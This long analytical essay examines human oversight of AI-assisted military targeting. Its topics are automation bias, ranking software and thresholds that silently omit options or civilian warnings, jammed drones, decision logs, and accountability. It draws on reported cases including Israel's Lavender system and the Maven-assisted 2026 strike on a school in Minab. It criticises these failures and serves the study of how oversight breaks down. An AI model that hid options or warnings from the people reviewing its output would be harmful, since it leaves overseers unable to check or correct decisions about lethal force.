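Telling the crews to trust the machine more might have saved the airliner, but it would not have saved the Tornado. Both crews believed they were under attack, and each settled on the interpretation that the aircraft was a threat. What they expected to see may have mattered more than their attitude to computers.

### The triage trap

The data that could have corrected the mistake was available aboard the Vincennes. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, is more worried about cases in which such information never reaches the commander. In January 2026 he described a "triage trap", in which AI determines which options people see before they start to weigh them. He distinguishes this from automation bias, in which a commander sees several options but gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends.

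In the valley, for example, software that ranked the three options by speed might have shown the chief of the combat operations division only the plan to divert the fighters. The chief could have studied that plan for an hour and found nothing wrong with it, without learning that another option was to follow the launcher back to its depot. More time for review would have helped only if the chief had used it to ask what other options there were.

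Talbert's main example comes from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. An AI system was searching hotel surveillance video for a member of the opposing team, who left by a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise. The software ranked the video from that exit below more confident matches from other cameras. After another sensor suggested that someone had left, an analyst rewound the video and only then found the person, by recognising an uneven walk. Nothing had malfunctioned, and an opponent who learns what such software overlooks can exploit it deliberately.

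Talbert presents this single anecdote as an illustration, not proof. He also cites reports, which he calls politically contested, that Israeli operators spent little time reviewing targets proposed by the Lavender system. His distinction is less clear-cut than he suggests, because failing to notice something the machine did not flag is already an error of omission. Human staff leave out options too, and he accepts that the problem is older than AI.

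Even so, the argument exposes a gap in the aircraft experiments, which always gave participants both possible answers, "friendly" and "enemy". A cadet could score perfectly on such a test and still approve a bad strike because the software had left out a better option. Talbert's main remedy is to require systems to show competing explanations and alternative targets.

### What training can and cannot mend

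Experience seems to make people less dependent on machine advice. In the pathology experiment, reliance fell by 0.06 on the scale from 0 to 1 with each step up in professional experience, for example from 5–10 years to 10–15. The countdown raised reliance by about as much. In the nine-country experiment, people who got every practice round right changed their answers after an algorithm's advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. Being good at the task may protect people from relying too much on machine advice at least as well as knowing about AI does.

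A one-day course in AI might even do harm by turning a sceptic into someone who trusts the software too much, if the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found reflects how individuals change as they learn. Their data cannot confirm this, because they compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through a course.

Specific training looks more promising than general warnings. The warning that labels could be wrong may have led the Australian cadets to ignore the correct labels too. Practice with false alarms would have prepared the Patriot crew for the mistake they faced.

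Training cannot make up for orders that reward speed alone. Kahn and colleagues note that standard procedures may instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who follows such procedures will rely on it too much, even if the officer's own trust is well calibrated. Training also cannot supply missing evidence. In the harder rounds at West Point, one of the three features that distinguished the aircraft was completely hidden, so even a perfect cadet could not check the advice. The researchers excluded those rounds when they measured errors of commission, but an officer in combat may have to decide without that evidence.

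## Decision points that no one can observe

The cadets at West Point could at least tell that part of each aircraft was out of view. People who use military software often cannot tell that anything is missing, because a program may have dropped an option or a warning before they looked at the screen. Software can also make a choice too fast for anyone to follow, or aboard a drone that has lost contact with its operator.

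### Who can see a decision

In 1979, the philosopher Moor used a checkers program to show what a decision consists of. The program analyses the position, finds the available moves, evaluates them and selects one. Moor called this a paradigm of decision making, although no person chooses the move. To observe such a decision, someone has to see the options, the grounds for preferring one, and the selection.

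The observer could be the operator, who needs to see the decision in time to act on it, or the operator's commander, who needs to know while new orders can still make a difference. It could also be an investigator, who may have months to examine the decision but has only the evidence that survived.

Decisions in a headquarters used to be fairly easy to observe. A US Army general told Breaking Defense that the officers for intelligence, operations and fire support would stand around a map with the command's lawyer, who always had a say on whether a plan was legal. Everyone present heard the options, and an investigator could interview them afterwards, although the commander might still have kept the real reason for a choice private. The general expected chances for such discussions to become "few and far between".

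Engineers treat observability as a design requirement. According to a US National Academies report, which cites earlier research on human-machine teams, a machine teammate should act "neither capriciously nor unobservably".

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, argue that as military AI becomes more autonomous, people exercise their authority more "upstream", when they design, program and authorise a system, and less at the moment of action. It also becomes harder to say who caused a given result. They write mainly about tempo and software that filters information, but distance can also prevent people from observing a decision, when a weapon keeps operating out of contact.

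### Speed and the automatic gun

The Phalanx gun on USS Gravely shot down a missile when it was about a mile, or some five seconds, from the ship. In that time an automatic gun has to measure the object's path, compare it with its firing criteria and shoot. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* describes automated air defences as completing engagements without human intervention, but only in a narrow set of circumstances and using parameters that a person set in advance.

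Suppose the engineers of an imaginary gun set it to ignore anything slower than 1,000 km/h. It can then fire at a cruise missile flying at 1,100 km/h but not at airliners, which cruise at about 900 km/h. It will also ignore a drone that approaches at 180 km/h. If the drone kills six sailors, the engineers made the decision not to fire, at a desk, perhaps years before. The captain made another decision by relying on the gun in waters where the enemy flies slow drones. The engineers and the captain both made their decisions at human speed, and an investigator can find out who they were and what the tests had shown.

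Several writers recommend deliberately moving judgement to these earlier moments. *Meaningful human command* (2023) argues that because war is speeding up and human thought is not, people with the proper authority should choose a system's permitted actions beforehand, with expert advice and without time pressure. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* calls last-minute human overrides the least trustworthy way to correct an algorithm's errors. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* argues that many systems work too fast and at too large a scale for people to challenge them in use, and that people with the skills to question a system need to do so when engineers build it and regularly afterwards.

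Defence in Depth's *AI in Defence of Uncertainty* (2019) uses an incident from the Falklands War in 1982 to argue that legal checklists are not a sufficient safeguard. An aircraft was flying towards the British fleet on an intercept course, with a profile that looked hostile. The rules of engagement and the law both allowed Admiral Woodward to shoot it down, but he chose not to. It was a Brazilian airliner flying from Durban to Rio de Janeiro.

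Rules of engagement permit a commander to fire but don't require it. A gun that fires whenever its criteria are met removes that choice. Programmers could add a check against airline routes, but only if one of them had thought of it beforehand. Woodward's case is mainly an argument against automatic firing when there is time to look again. It is a weaker argument against last-ditch defences, because nobody could have made his judgement in five seconds.

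Sometimes the shortage of time is a choice, as it was for the officer with 400 targets to approve in a shift. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) distinguish this induced scarcity from inherent scarcity. The missile's five seconds are inherent, but a headquarters that presses its staff to keep up with the software could make its decisions visible again by slowing down.

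### Distance and the jammed drone

Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator, often in the last part of the flight. *The human firewall*, a paper by the consultancy Nous Group, reports that Ukrainian units have used drones whose software helps them lock onto supply equipment and vehicles even when the link is degraded.

In a hypothetical attack, an operator watching a drone's video selects a supply truck on a country road. A jammer cuts the link when the drone is one kilometre away. At 100 km/h, the drone will reach the truck in 36 seconds, during which the operator sees only static.

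If the software keeps following the same truck, it is carrying out a choice that the operator made with the truck in view. War on the Rocks makes this point about fire-and-forget munitions. But nobody can see whether something has changed since then, such as a bus stopping beside the truck. How much that matters depends on how long the weapon flies without anyone watching the target. Suppose that people come within range of the blast at random, once every ten minutes on average. The chance that nobody has arrived is exp(−0.6/10), or 94%, after 36 seconds and 14% after 20 minutes.

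If smoke breaks the drone's lock on the operator's chosen truck and the software switches to a similar-looking vehicle, that is a new targeting decision, and the vehicle might be an ambulance. Whether this can happen depends on how engineers programmed the drone to respond to losing its target. It could search again, fly on to the last known position or abandon the attack, though it would still have to come down somewhere with its warhead. The remaining human judgement lies in that design choice, in tests under jamming, in the commander's decision to send such drones down a road that civilians use, and in the operator's selection of the truck.

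Weapons that people cannot recall are much older than AI. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* traces a line from the Norden bombsight of the Second World War, which helped bombardiers calculate when to release their bombs, through the laser-guided bombs of the Vietnam War to later guidance kits. Each shifted some of the operator's burden to a machine. But a drone that searches again for a target is working out what to hit, a choice that a person made when using the bombsight.

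The drone is also harder to investigate than the gun. A ship usually still has its radar records after its gun fires. The jamming that blocks the operator's commands may also stop the drone from sending its records, and the explosion destroys what is on board. The operator's station has video only up to the moment the link failed. Unless another drone was filming or investigators can reach the road, nobody may learn what happened in the last 36 seconds.

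### Virtuality and the options that never appear

Some decisions take place entirely in data, as when a program leaves an item off a list. They produce no visible sign, such as gunfire or a missing drone, so people have no reason to suspect that anything happened. Annett and Giordano call military AI systems "epistemic actors", meaning that they determine which data count, which patterns have priority and which options commanders receive.

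A threshold is the simplest example. Suppose software examines 1,000 vehicles, 20 of which are missile launchers, and gives each a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a launcher. If it shows analysts everything above 0.8, they see 40 vehicles, including 15 launchers. If it shows everything above 0.7, they see 150, including 19 launchers. At a minute per vehicle, the lower setting takes them almost two more hours. Whoever picks 0.8 accepts missing four more launchers to save that time. This may be the right choice, but it is the kind commanders make, even though it can look like a technical setting.

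The same threshold can do more harm if the software also uses it for civilians, reporting them only when its score for their presence exceeds 0.8. A house with a 70% chance of containing a family would then appear on the screen without a warning, though for most strikes a commander would want to know about a 10% chance. Even a careful, rested and well-trained officer may approve the strike with no sign that a family could be inside.

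Human review does little to catch errors of omission. In an example from *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), software wrongly flags somebody as a threat, and a person who checks the footage sees no weapon. If the software had failed to flag an armed man, nobody would have opened the footage. Even a flagged item may be hard to check if the reviewer receives only a summary of thousands of data points. Carleton University's *The Accelerated Swivel Chair* says this problem makes verification "structurally impossible". That is an overstatement if the reviewer can open the original images, but a fair description if the reviewer has only the summary.

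A tendency that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called "what you see is all there is" makes the gap worse. Amoroso and colleagues cite his finding that people build the best story they can from the information in front of them and treat missing information as if it did not exist. Imagining what a list of targets omits takes more effort than seeing what is on it.

In the second part of their essay, Annett and Giordano rank systems on five levels, from tools that only assist people to systems that adapt and act on their own. As autonomy rises, judgement moves away from the point of action. But the level of autonomy is a poor guide to how well people can observe a decision. The automatic gun ranks near the top, among systems that select and act within a defined mission, yet its criteria may fit on one page. Ranking software only advises, which puts it on the second level, but it can hide a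 decision from the operator, the commander and the investigator alike. Annett and Giordano partly allow for this, writing that risk rises when human engagement weakens, whatever the level of autonomy, and that existing intelligence and surveillance systems have already narrowed the options before any human review. They name no system and give no figures to support the second claim.

The difficulty also weakens the division of labour that Murray and colleagues propose, in which a person keeps the decision because handing it to a machine would reduce accountability too much. If the machine has already removed the warning about the family at the "orient" step, the person at the "decide" step can use only the information that is left.

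### One hundred images from six terabytes

A white paper that NATO hosted in March 2026 describes drones that collect 6 terabytes of data, which filtering reduces to 100 images of 4 megabytes each. Those images total 400 megabytes, or about 0.007% of what the drones collected.

The figure is correct and sounds alarming, but it does not measure how much relevant information was lost. Most surveillance data is repetitive. A camera that films an empty road for an hour at 30 frames a second records 108,000 nearly identical frames, and one of them may be enough. The share also depends on file formats. If engineers compressed the original data to a tenth of its size, the 100 images would become 0.07% of the total, although people would still see the same pictures. The most important item could also be tiny, such as a short text from a patrol reporting that a school has reopened. Relevance to a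 particular decision is different from both volume and veracity, which *Big Data in ISR*, from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), lists as separate attributes of data.

People could not have looked at everything anyway. Six terabytes would hold 1.5 million images of that size, and viewing one every second would take more than 400 hours. Without software, the staff would have looked at a small part of the data, perhaps chosen by habit or by whoever was on shift.

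A better measure is how many of the discarded items would have changed the decision. Staff can estimate this by checking a random sample. Suppose the software divides the data into 10,000 clips and discards nearly all of them. Analysts watch a random 300 of the discarded clips and find nothing that matters. By a common statistical rule, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 3/300, or 1%, of the discarded clips matter. The discarded clips could still include about 100 important ones, and any one of those could change a decision about whether to bomb a building.

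Sampling single clips also misses patterns. A child walking past a gate at eight in the morning means little by itself. If 20 children do so every weekday, the building is probably a school. An analyst would have to see footage from several mornings together to notice this.

### Whether approval is still a decision

One argument holds that a person who approves a proposal without seeing the alternatives has not made a decision. According to Moor, deciding involves finding options, evaluating them and selecting one. If software did all of this and showed the officer only the option it selected, the officer merely agreed to the software's decision. Amoroso and colleagues call such an arrangement "a procedural façade of control", because the person cannot serve as a check on the system's failures.

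The argument is slightly too strong. An officer who sees only one plan can still refuse it, and so has at least two options. But the officer cannot judge whether a better plan exists, which is Talbert's triage trap. This matters in war because the law requires attackers to take feasible precautions to spare civilians when choosing weapons and methods. An officer cannot know that a smaller bomb would have been enough if the software never listed one.

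The reply is that commanders have always worked from filtered reports. Groen, a former intelligence officer, told Breaking Defense that he had briefed commanders with slides and a red, amber and green chart from the day before, which did not reflect what the enemy was doing that day. As a result, small units went into very dangerous places without current intelligence. If relying on information filtered by others meant that a commander had not made a decision, few generals would ever have made one. The fire commanders whom Klein and colleagues interviewed also rarely compared options, but it would be odd to say that they decided nothing when they ordered a crew out of a burning house.

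But those fire commanders had been watching the fire, and could think of another plan as soon as the first one failed. An officer needs a way to reach the alternatives, even without looking at all of them. With a human staff, a general can ask the intelligence officer what she left out and why. She may also mention something odd that fits none of the headings on her chart. Software can offer part of this if it keeps the rejected options and lets people open them, but an officer with only ten seconds to decide won't have time to look.

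A software filter makes the same mistake everywhere it is used. Imagine 20 headquarters, each with an analyst who has an even chance of overlooking a launcher under a new type of camouflage net. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 overlook it is about one in a million. If all 20 rely on the same program, and there is an even chance that it misses launchers under such nets, the chance is one in two. Real analysts share training and habits, so the difference is smaller in practice, but at least one headquarters is still more likely to notice the launcher if their blind spots differ.

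Engineers can test a software filter in a way that nobody can test a tired captain filtering reports. They can rerun the same data with a different threshold, such as 0.7, and list everything that would have appeared. Filtered information is normal, and software could make the filtering easier to examine, depending on what the system records.

Another War on the Rocks article suggests a more useful way to frame the dispute, by asking which steps of a decision people should be responsible for. For example, an armed force might let software find vehicles and rank aircraft but require people to set the threshold for warnings about civilians.

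### What a log can restore

Many proposals for accountability rely on records. *AI for Military Decision Making*, a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that officers document AI flaws and users' mistakes much as the military services already report mishaps. Annett and Giordano want "auditable decision logs".

For the ranking software, a useful log would contain the input data, the program version, the thresholds, the rejected options with their scores, and what was on the officer's screen and for how long. An investigator could find that the software had scored the family's presence at 0.7 and hidden the warning. If the log contains only the 100 images that people saw, it cannot show what they missed. Keeping the rest is expensive. A force that collects 6 terabytes on each of ten missions a day would accumulate about 22,000 terabytes a year. Someone has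 to decide what to delete, which also affects what investigators can learn.

| Case | Where judgement moved | What a log can restore | What it cannot restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic gun | Firing criteria, tests, the order to switch to automatic | The object's track, the criteria and the time of firing | Whether a person would have held fire |
| Jammed drone | Choice of target, behaviour after losing it, the decision to launch | Events up to the loss of the link | The last seconds, if the records were on the drone |
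| Ranking software | Thresholds, ranking rules, choice of data | Rejected options and their scores, if the system kept them | Options that the software never generated |

A log cannot give the operator another chance to intervene, and it cannot show what a person understood. The recordings from the Vincennes showed that crew members had misreported the airliner's movements, but not why. The machine's part in that disaster was easier to reconstruct than the crew's. With software based on neural networks, the machine's part may not be easier to reconstruct, because a log can record a score of 0.76 without showing what in the image produced it.

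Records can also preserve an error as fact. If a target database is out of date, the log will show that the staff followed it correctly. Press reports say the database was out of date before the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Annett and Giordano warn of a related problem when people assess the results of a strike through the same data system that recommended it. If a program can no longer find a launcher in new images, it may record the launcher as destroyed when the crew has just put a different net over it.

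The quality of a decision is even harder to judge. Pfaff (2026) points out in *Fighting with Data* that a failed plan may have been the best one available, and a successful plan may have rested on a spurious correlation. An analyst can check the label "tank" against the picture, but often has nothing similar to check a forecast of the enemy's intentions against. For such forecasts, an investigator can establish whether the staff asked sensible questions, but perhaps not whether the software gave a sensible answer.

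Logging also changes how people behave. Amoroso and colleagues note that officers risk personal blame if they override the software and the override goes wrong, but can blame the AI if they accept bad advice. Logging only overrides would strengthen the incentive to accept the software's advice, so logs should record acceptances in the same detail.

### Who is responsible

If the officer approves the strike on the house and the family dies, the state remains responsible under international law for what its forces did, whether the mistake came from a person or a program. Holding an individual responsible is harder. The International Committee of the Red Cross says that humans must judge whether an attack is lawful, but that decision-support systems may make it harder to hold individuals criminally responsible.

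The officer who signed the approval is the obvious candidate, but had authority without the necessary information. *A Causal Taxonomy of Human Runtime Involvement in AI Systems* (2026) argues that people need capacity, information and authority, as well as the right place in the process, for their involvement to be effective. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) compares such cases to a self-driving car that abruptly hands a difficult traffic situation to its driver. Someone who had too little time or awareness to intervene was never in control, and the fault lies in the design. Wagner, in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems that are automatic except for a human rubber stamp.

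This defence would not excuse an officer who knew that the software hid warnings, or who had time to open the footage and did not. It may also give commanders a reason to avoid learning how their software works.

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, insists that responsibility must stay with the humans who decide when and how to use force, without being diluted or displaced. On this view, the captain who switched on the automatic gun and whoever approved its criteria are responsible for what it does. The principle is less help with the strike on the house, where the dispute is about who decided. The engineers wrote the program without knowing where the force would use it, and the officer who knew the place did not know the threshold.

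Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) use the term "integrators" for the people who connect a developer's software to a headquarters' data and procedures. They argue that integrators carry a responsibility that others often neglect, because integrators have to understand both the developers and the users. An integrator may be the only person who knows both that the threshold is 0.8 and that officers read a blank screen as "no civilians".

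Giving the officer a larger role would not make responsibility easy to trace. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds an unavoidable trade-off between responsibility and explainability when people work inside a machine's process. For example, an officer who questions the software 40 times, changes its settings and merges two of its plans has clearly influenced the strike, but an investigator may struggle to tell which part of the result came from the officer.

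The threshold is easier to trace to a person, if somebody chose it. An integrator who set it at 0.8 after seeing tests in which that setting hid a third of the families had the information and the power to change it. If 0.8 was only the manufacturer's default, the log will show the value but not who chose it. The commander who put the software into use without asking what it would leave out then comes closest to having made the decision.

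## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

Detailed accounts from the wars in Gaza and Iran describe how staff review targets when software helps supply hundreds of them. Most of these accounts come from unnamed officers and officials. Neither Israel nor the United States has published the records needed to check them, such as how long reviewers spent on each target and how many they rejected.

### Lavender and the 20-second approvals

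In April 2024, the allied news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on Lavender, an Israeli program that scored Gaza residents on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the outlets that the program had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war, and that a sample check had found about 10% of the names were wrong. They said an officer spent about 20 seconds on each low-ranking suspect before approving a strike, mostly to make sure that the target was a man.

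That check could catch only one kind of mistake. The officers assumed the groups had no women fighters, so a woman on the list had to be an error. But a man who shared a militant's name or was using a militant's former phone would pass. If the account is right, human approval stopped very few wrong strikes.

Workload alone does not explain the 20 seconds spent on each target. One officer described handling dozens of targets a day this way. At that rate, 48 targets take 16 minutes, and an officer with no other duties could have spent ten minutes on each in an eight-hour shift. These officers may well have had other duties, and they also described constant pressure from above to produce more targets.

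The Israeli military denied the account, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Much of this denial concerns the system's purpose and the rules. The officers were describing what people did, and an analyst can follow a rule requiring independent examination while spending only 20 seconds on a target.

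Later reporting disputes the story more directly. Kahn and colleagues, citing 2024 reporting by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, write that the early account of approvals within seconds was "likely incorrect". They think Israel's use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. They make this point in a footnote and do not develop it, so it is a weak basis for dismissing the accounts of six witnesses.

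In their version, commanders made the main decision when they accepted a list on which one name in ten was wrong. About 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it would have been there by mistake before any reviewer opened a file. Reviewers could then have reduced the harm only by finding those mistakes, which takes evidence as well as time. Both accounts may be partly true, since a commander who has accepted that error rate has little reason to ask for a longer review.

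### How the Maven Smart System works

More is public about the American system. Project Maven began in 2017 as an experiment in searching drone video for objects that analysts might miss, according to a Newsmax explainer. Its main product today is the Maven Smart System, made by the company Palantir. US staff use it to plan and coordinate much of their targeting.

The system first combines data from more than 150 inputs, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, Bloomberg's reconstruction of the war's worst known targeting error, published in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026. An expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told Newsmax that the system was "essentially an overlay" that combines satellite images, sensor readings and intelligence on troops. Image-recognition models search some of this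 data for vehicles, people and equipment.

A user can then turn something on the map into a proposed target and move it through the later steps of the kill chain by clicking and dragging. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the software can also suggest targets, rank them, and recommend how to strike them, taking account of munitions and fuel. A commander chooses among the options. Users can ask the system questions in ordinary language, and a language model scans and summarises documents for them. At the start of the Iran war, that model was Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon then moved to replace it because Anthropic had demanded that nobody use it for fully automated strikes or for tracking US citizens.

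In March 2026, according to Albergotti, the AI in Maven served mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, such as the launcher in the valley, and much less to check buildings already on a target list. This matters for Iran, where many of the first targets were buildings.

The best-known measure of Maven's savings is the reduction in staff. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco, write that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with only 20 people, performed about as well as the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which needed more than 2,000 support staff. They add that the corps cut targeting time by a factor of 100. That cannot be a comparison with the 2003 cell if the two performed about equally, and the figure may instead be the ratio of staff numbers, 2,000 divided by 20.

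Even if the comparison is fair, it covers only the people who process targets. Albergotti describes thousands of others who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists, often years ahead. Maven lets a small staff use this intelligence much faster, but does not by itself make it more accurate. A cell of 20 also has fewer people who might remember that a building has changed.

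### The pace in Iran and the time for review

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures cited by Newsmax. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports a total of 13,000 by the end of the first month. That is an average of about 430 a day, which is consistent with the CSIS figures.

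A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. A single team reviewing each target just before the strike would have only slightly more time than the officer with 400 targets in an eight-hour shift, who had 72 seconds for each.

But a headquarters can have more than one team. Suppose that each target needs 20 minutes of scrutiny. A thousand targets then take 20,000 minutes, and a day has 1,440, so about 14 teams would have to work round the clock:

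| Targets a day | Average interval | Teams needed for 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4.8 minutes | 5 |
| 500 | 2.9 minutes | 7 |
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 14 |

Covering three shifts a day would take 42 teams instead of 14, or 168 people if each team has four people. That is a lot for one headquarters but very few for the US armed forces. Human review lasting 20 minutes was therefore possible at that pace with enough staff.

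The 86 seconds is also the average interval between strikes, not the time anyone spent reviewing a target. Central Command (Centcom), which runs US operations in the Middle East, maintains a target list that the United States has compiled over decades and that military lawyers check. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers would have looked at the targets again 24 to 48 hours before the strikes. If the staff had three days to review 1,000 targets, five teams could have spent 20 minutes on each. If they had a month, one team would have been enough, since it could have finished in about two weeks.

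Information prepared in advance goes out of date. A review in January may establish that a building is a barracks, but people could move in by the end of February. For a fixed target, the commander needs a record that is still accurate, which takes years of upkeep, and a recent look at the site, which may take only minutes.

After the opening days, staff presumably relied more on targets they found during the war, as the prepared list shrank and Iranian units moved. For this period, the daily rate is a better guide to the pressure on reviewers. At 400 a day, a target comes up every 3.6 minutes. Steven Feldstein, a former US official at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that the time operators had to review intelligence was "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow. He gave no measured times, and none are public.

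### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Researchers at the monitoring group Airwars spent months verifying the victims' identities. They named 157 dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger and 26 school staff, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. Iranian officials have given somewhat different totals.

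The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late November, but officials involved in it described the findings to Bloomberg. The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran conducted its own inquiry. The two accounts agree on most of the events, which began about a decade before the strike.

The US targeting database still listed the school's site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military force, although the school had operated there since 2016. The land had once belonged to an IRGC naval compound. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) describes Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which show that the school was less than 100 yards from the base and that a wall went up between them at some point from 2013 to 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls,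 a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

Bloomberg reported in June, in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), that an American intelligence analyst had noticed and recorded the changes in 2019. But the analyst typed the remark into a tool that was not linked to the official database. Other people reviewed the building several times over the following years, and none of them updated the entry. The New York Times found that targeting staff were using seven-year-old images.

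The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people entering data by hand. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, called it "unable to meet current needs". Its replacement is years late. Target data for countries other than Iran has also been out of date. In the mid-2010s, some US target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, US intelligence agencies needed more than a year to update the critical information on several thousand targets there.

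Diplomatic talks with Iran collapsed shortly before the war, and US staff then had to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets within days, according to a summary of Bloomberg's findings in The New Indian Express. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first assault that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the IRGC's navy was high on Centcom's list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old label, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day.

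In earlier wars, staff took hours to list proposed targets and assess how well each served the operation's aims. Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes. The site then went through further stages of human review, which traditionally involve imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Confidence that it was a military facility stayed high throughout. The multiple stages gave little protection because everyone seems to have started from the same wrong entry.

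After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Biden administration set up teams to map where civilians were, assess the risk to them and propose safer ways to strike. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said that Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the staff of several such teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and that Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one.

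Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory. Officials told Allam that the old policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the preceding year. Bloomberg's sources could not say whether the usual checks would have raised doubts about the Minab site.

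Some people at Centcom expected Maven to warn them if the intelligence behind a target was old or inconsistent. The investigators do not know why. This is an especially harmful kind of automation bias because Maven did not perform this check, so they could take the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound.

Image-recognition software that compares old and new satellite pictures of a site might have caught the change. Albergotti's sources said reviewers would normally ask for this comparison if they noticed an anomaly. But a reviewer with only an outdated picture would see nothing odd and so would have no reason to ask.

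Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people who knew the company's contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says. Palantir's defence is reasonable for the wrong label, which its software did not create, but weaker for Centcom staff's expectations of the software. Former senior officers work for Palantir at Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running, and some may have been able to correct the misunderstanding. Palantir has since added checks for outdated intelligence to Maven.

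### The UN mission's findings

The UN mission went further than the officials who spoke to Bloomberg, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. According to The Times of Israel's *US strike that hit Iran school was 'indiscriminate,' likely a war crime*, the mission said the failure to update the database and verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". It concluded that the United States had acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building.

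Part of the mission's evidence was that the school was easy to recognise. It had murals and a sign outside, and satellite images from before the strike reportedly show children in the courtyard. The mission also cited public statements by Trump and Hegseth that played down the protection of civilians, according to Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely in Iran School, Sports Complex*.

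Because missiles hit the school more than once, the mission also concluded that it "was the intended point of impact". This rules out a stray missile but does not show that anyone knew the building was a school. The finding is compatible with Bloomberg's account, in which the crews aimed at a building that the database listed as a naval facility. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* nevertheless presents the finding as intent to strike a civilian target.

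The mission interviewed 73 people and studied images and video, but the US government did not answer its questions. The mission is not a court, and its standard of "reasonable grounds to believe" is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. The White House dismissed the Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, and the Pentagon said its own investigation was continuing.

The laws of war require an attacker to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is military (Human Rights Watch, 2026), and what is feasible depends partly on the time available. A crew with five seconds to stop a missile can say that very little was feasible. But US planners were short of time because their own leaders had chosen when to start this war and how many targets to strike, which Amoroso and colleagues would call induced scarcity.

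The planners had a military reason to act quickly, because surprise mattered and Iranian boats, missiles and commanders would scatter after the first strikes. An attack on a real naval base might have achieved much less on the fifth day than on the first. That justifies striking quickly once the war began, but it is a weaker reason for not checking a recent image of each building beforehand.

### What speed caused and what stale data caused

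Albergotti argued in March that people were to blame for Minab, not AI. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* gives the software a much larger part. Neither description separates the failures that happened in a hurry from those that were already years old:

| Failure | When it arose | Would more time alone have corrected it? |
|---|---|---|
| The database listed a school as a military site | By 2016 | Probably not, since several reviews over the years did not |
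| The analyst's note went into an unconnected tool | 2019 | No |
| The civilian-harm team did not review the site | After the cuts of 2025 | No, because commanders had left the team out |
| Staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence | Unknown | No |
| Staff approved the site without a fresh look | Late February 2026 | Possibly, if they had used the time to look again |

The stale entry was a necessary cause of the strike. Military experts told Albergotti that the school would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school. With a correct database, the same staff could have worked just as fast with the same software, and this strike would not have happened.

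Speed is less clearly a cause, because people had failed to correct the mistake for seven years when they were not in a hurry. If Centcom had spent three more weeks rereading the same record, the result would probably have been the same. But the compressed schedule did remove a last opportunity to check the record against outside evidence.

That check need not have taken long. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, and an internet search might have found it too. At 15 minutes per target, searching public sources and comparing an old satellite image with a new one for all 1,000 targets would have taken 250 hours, or three eight-hour days for about 11 people. Centcom's civilian-harm team had ten people before the cuts. The estimate is rough, and some sites would have needed much longer, but it suggests that the planners could have rechecked every target and kept to their schedule.

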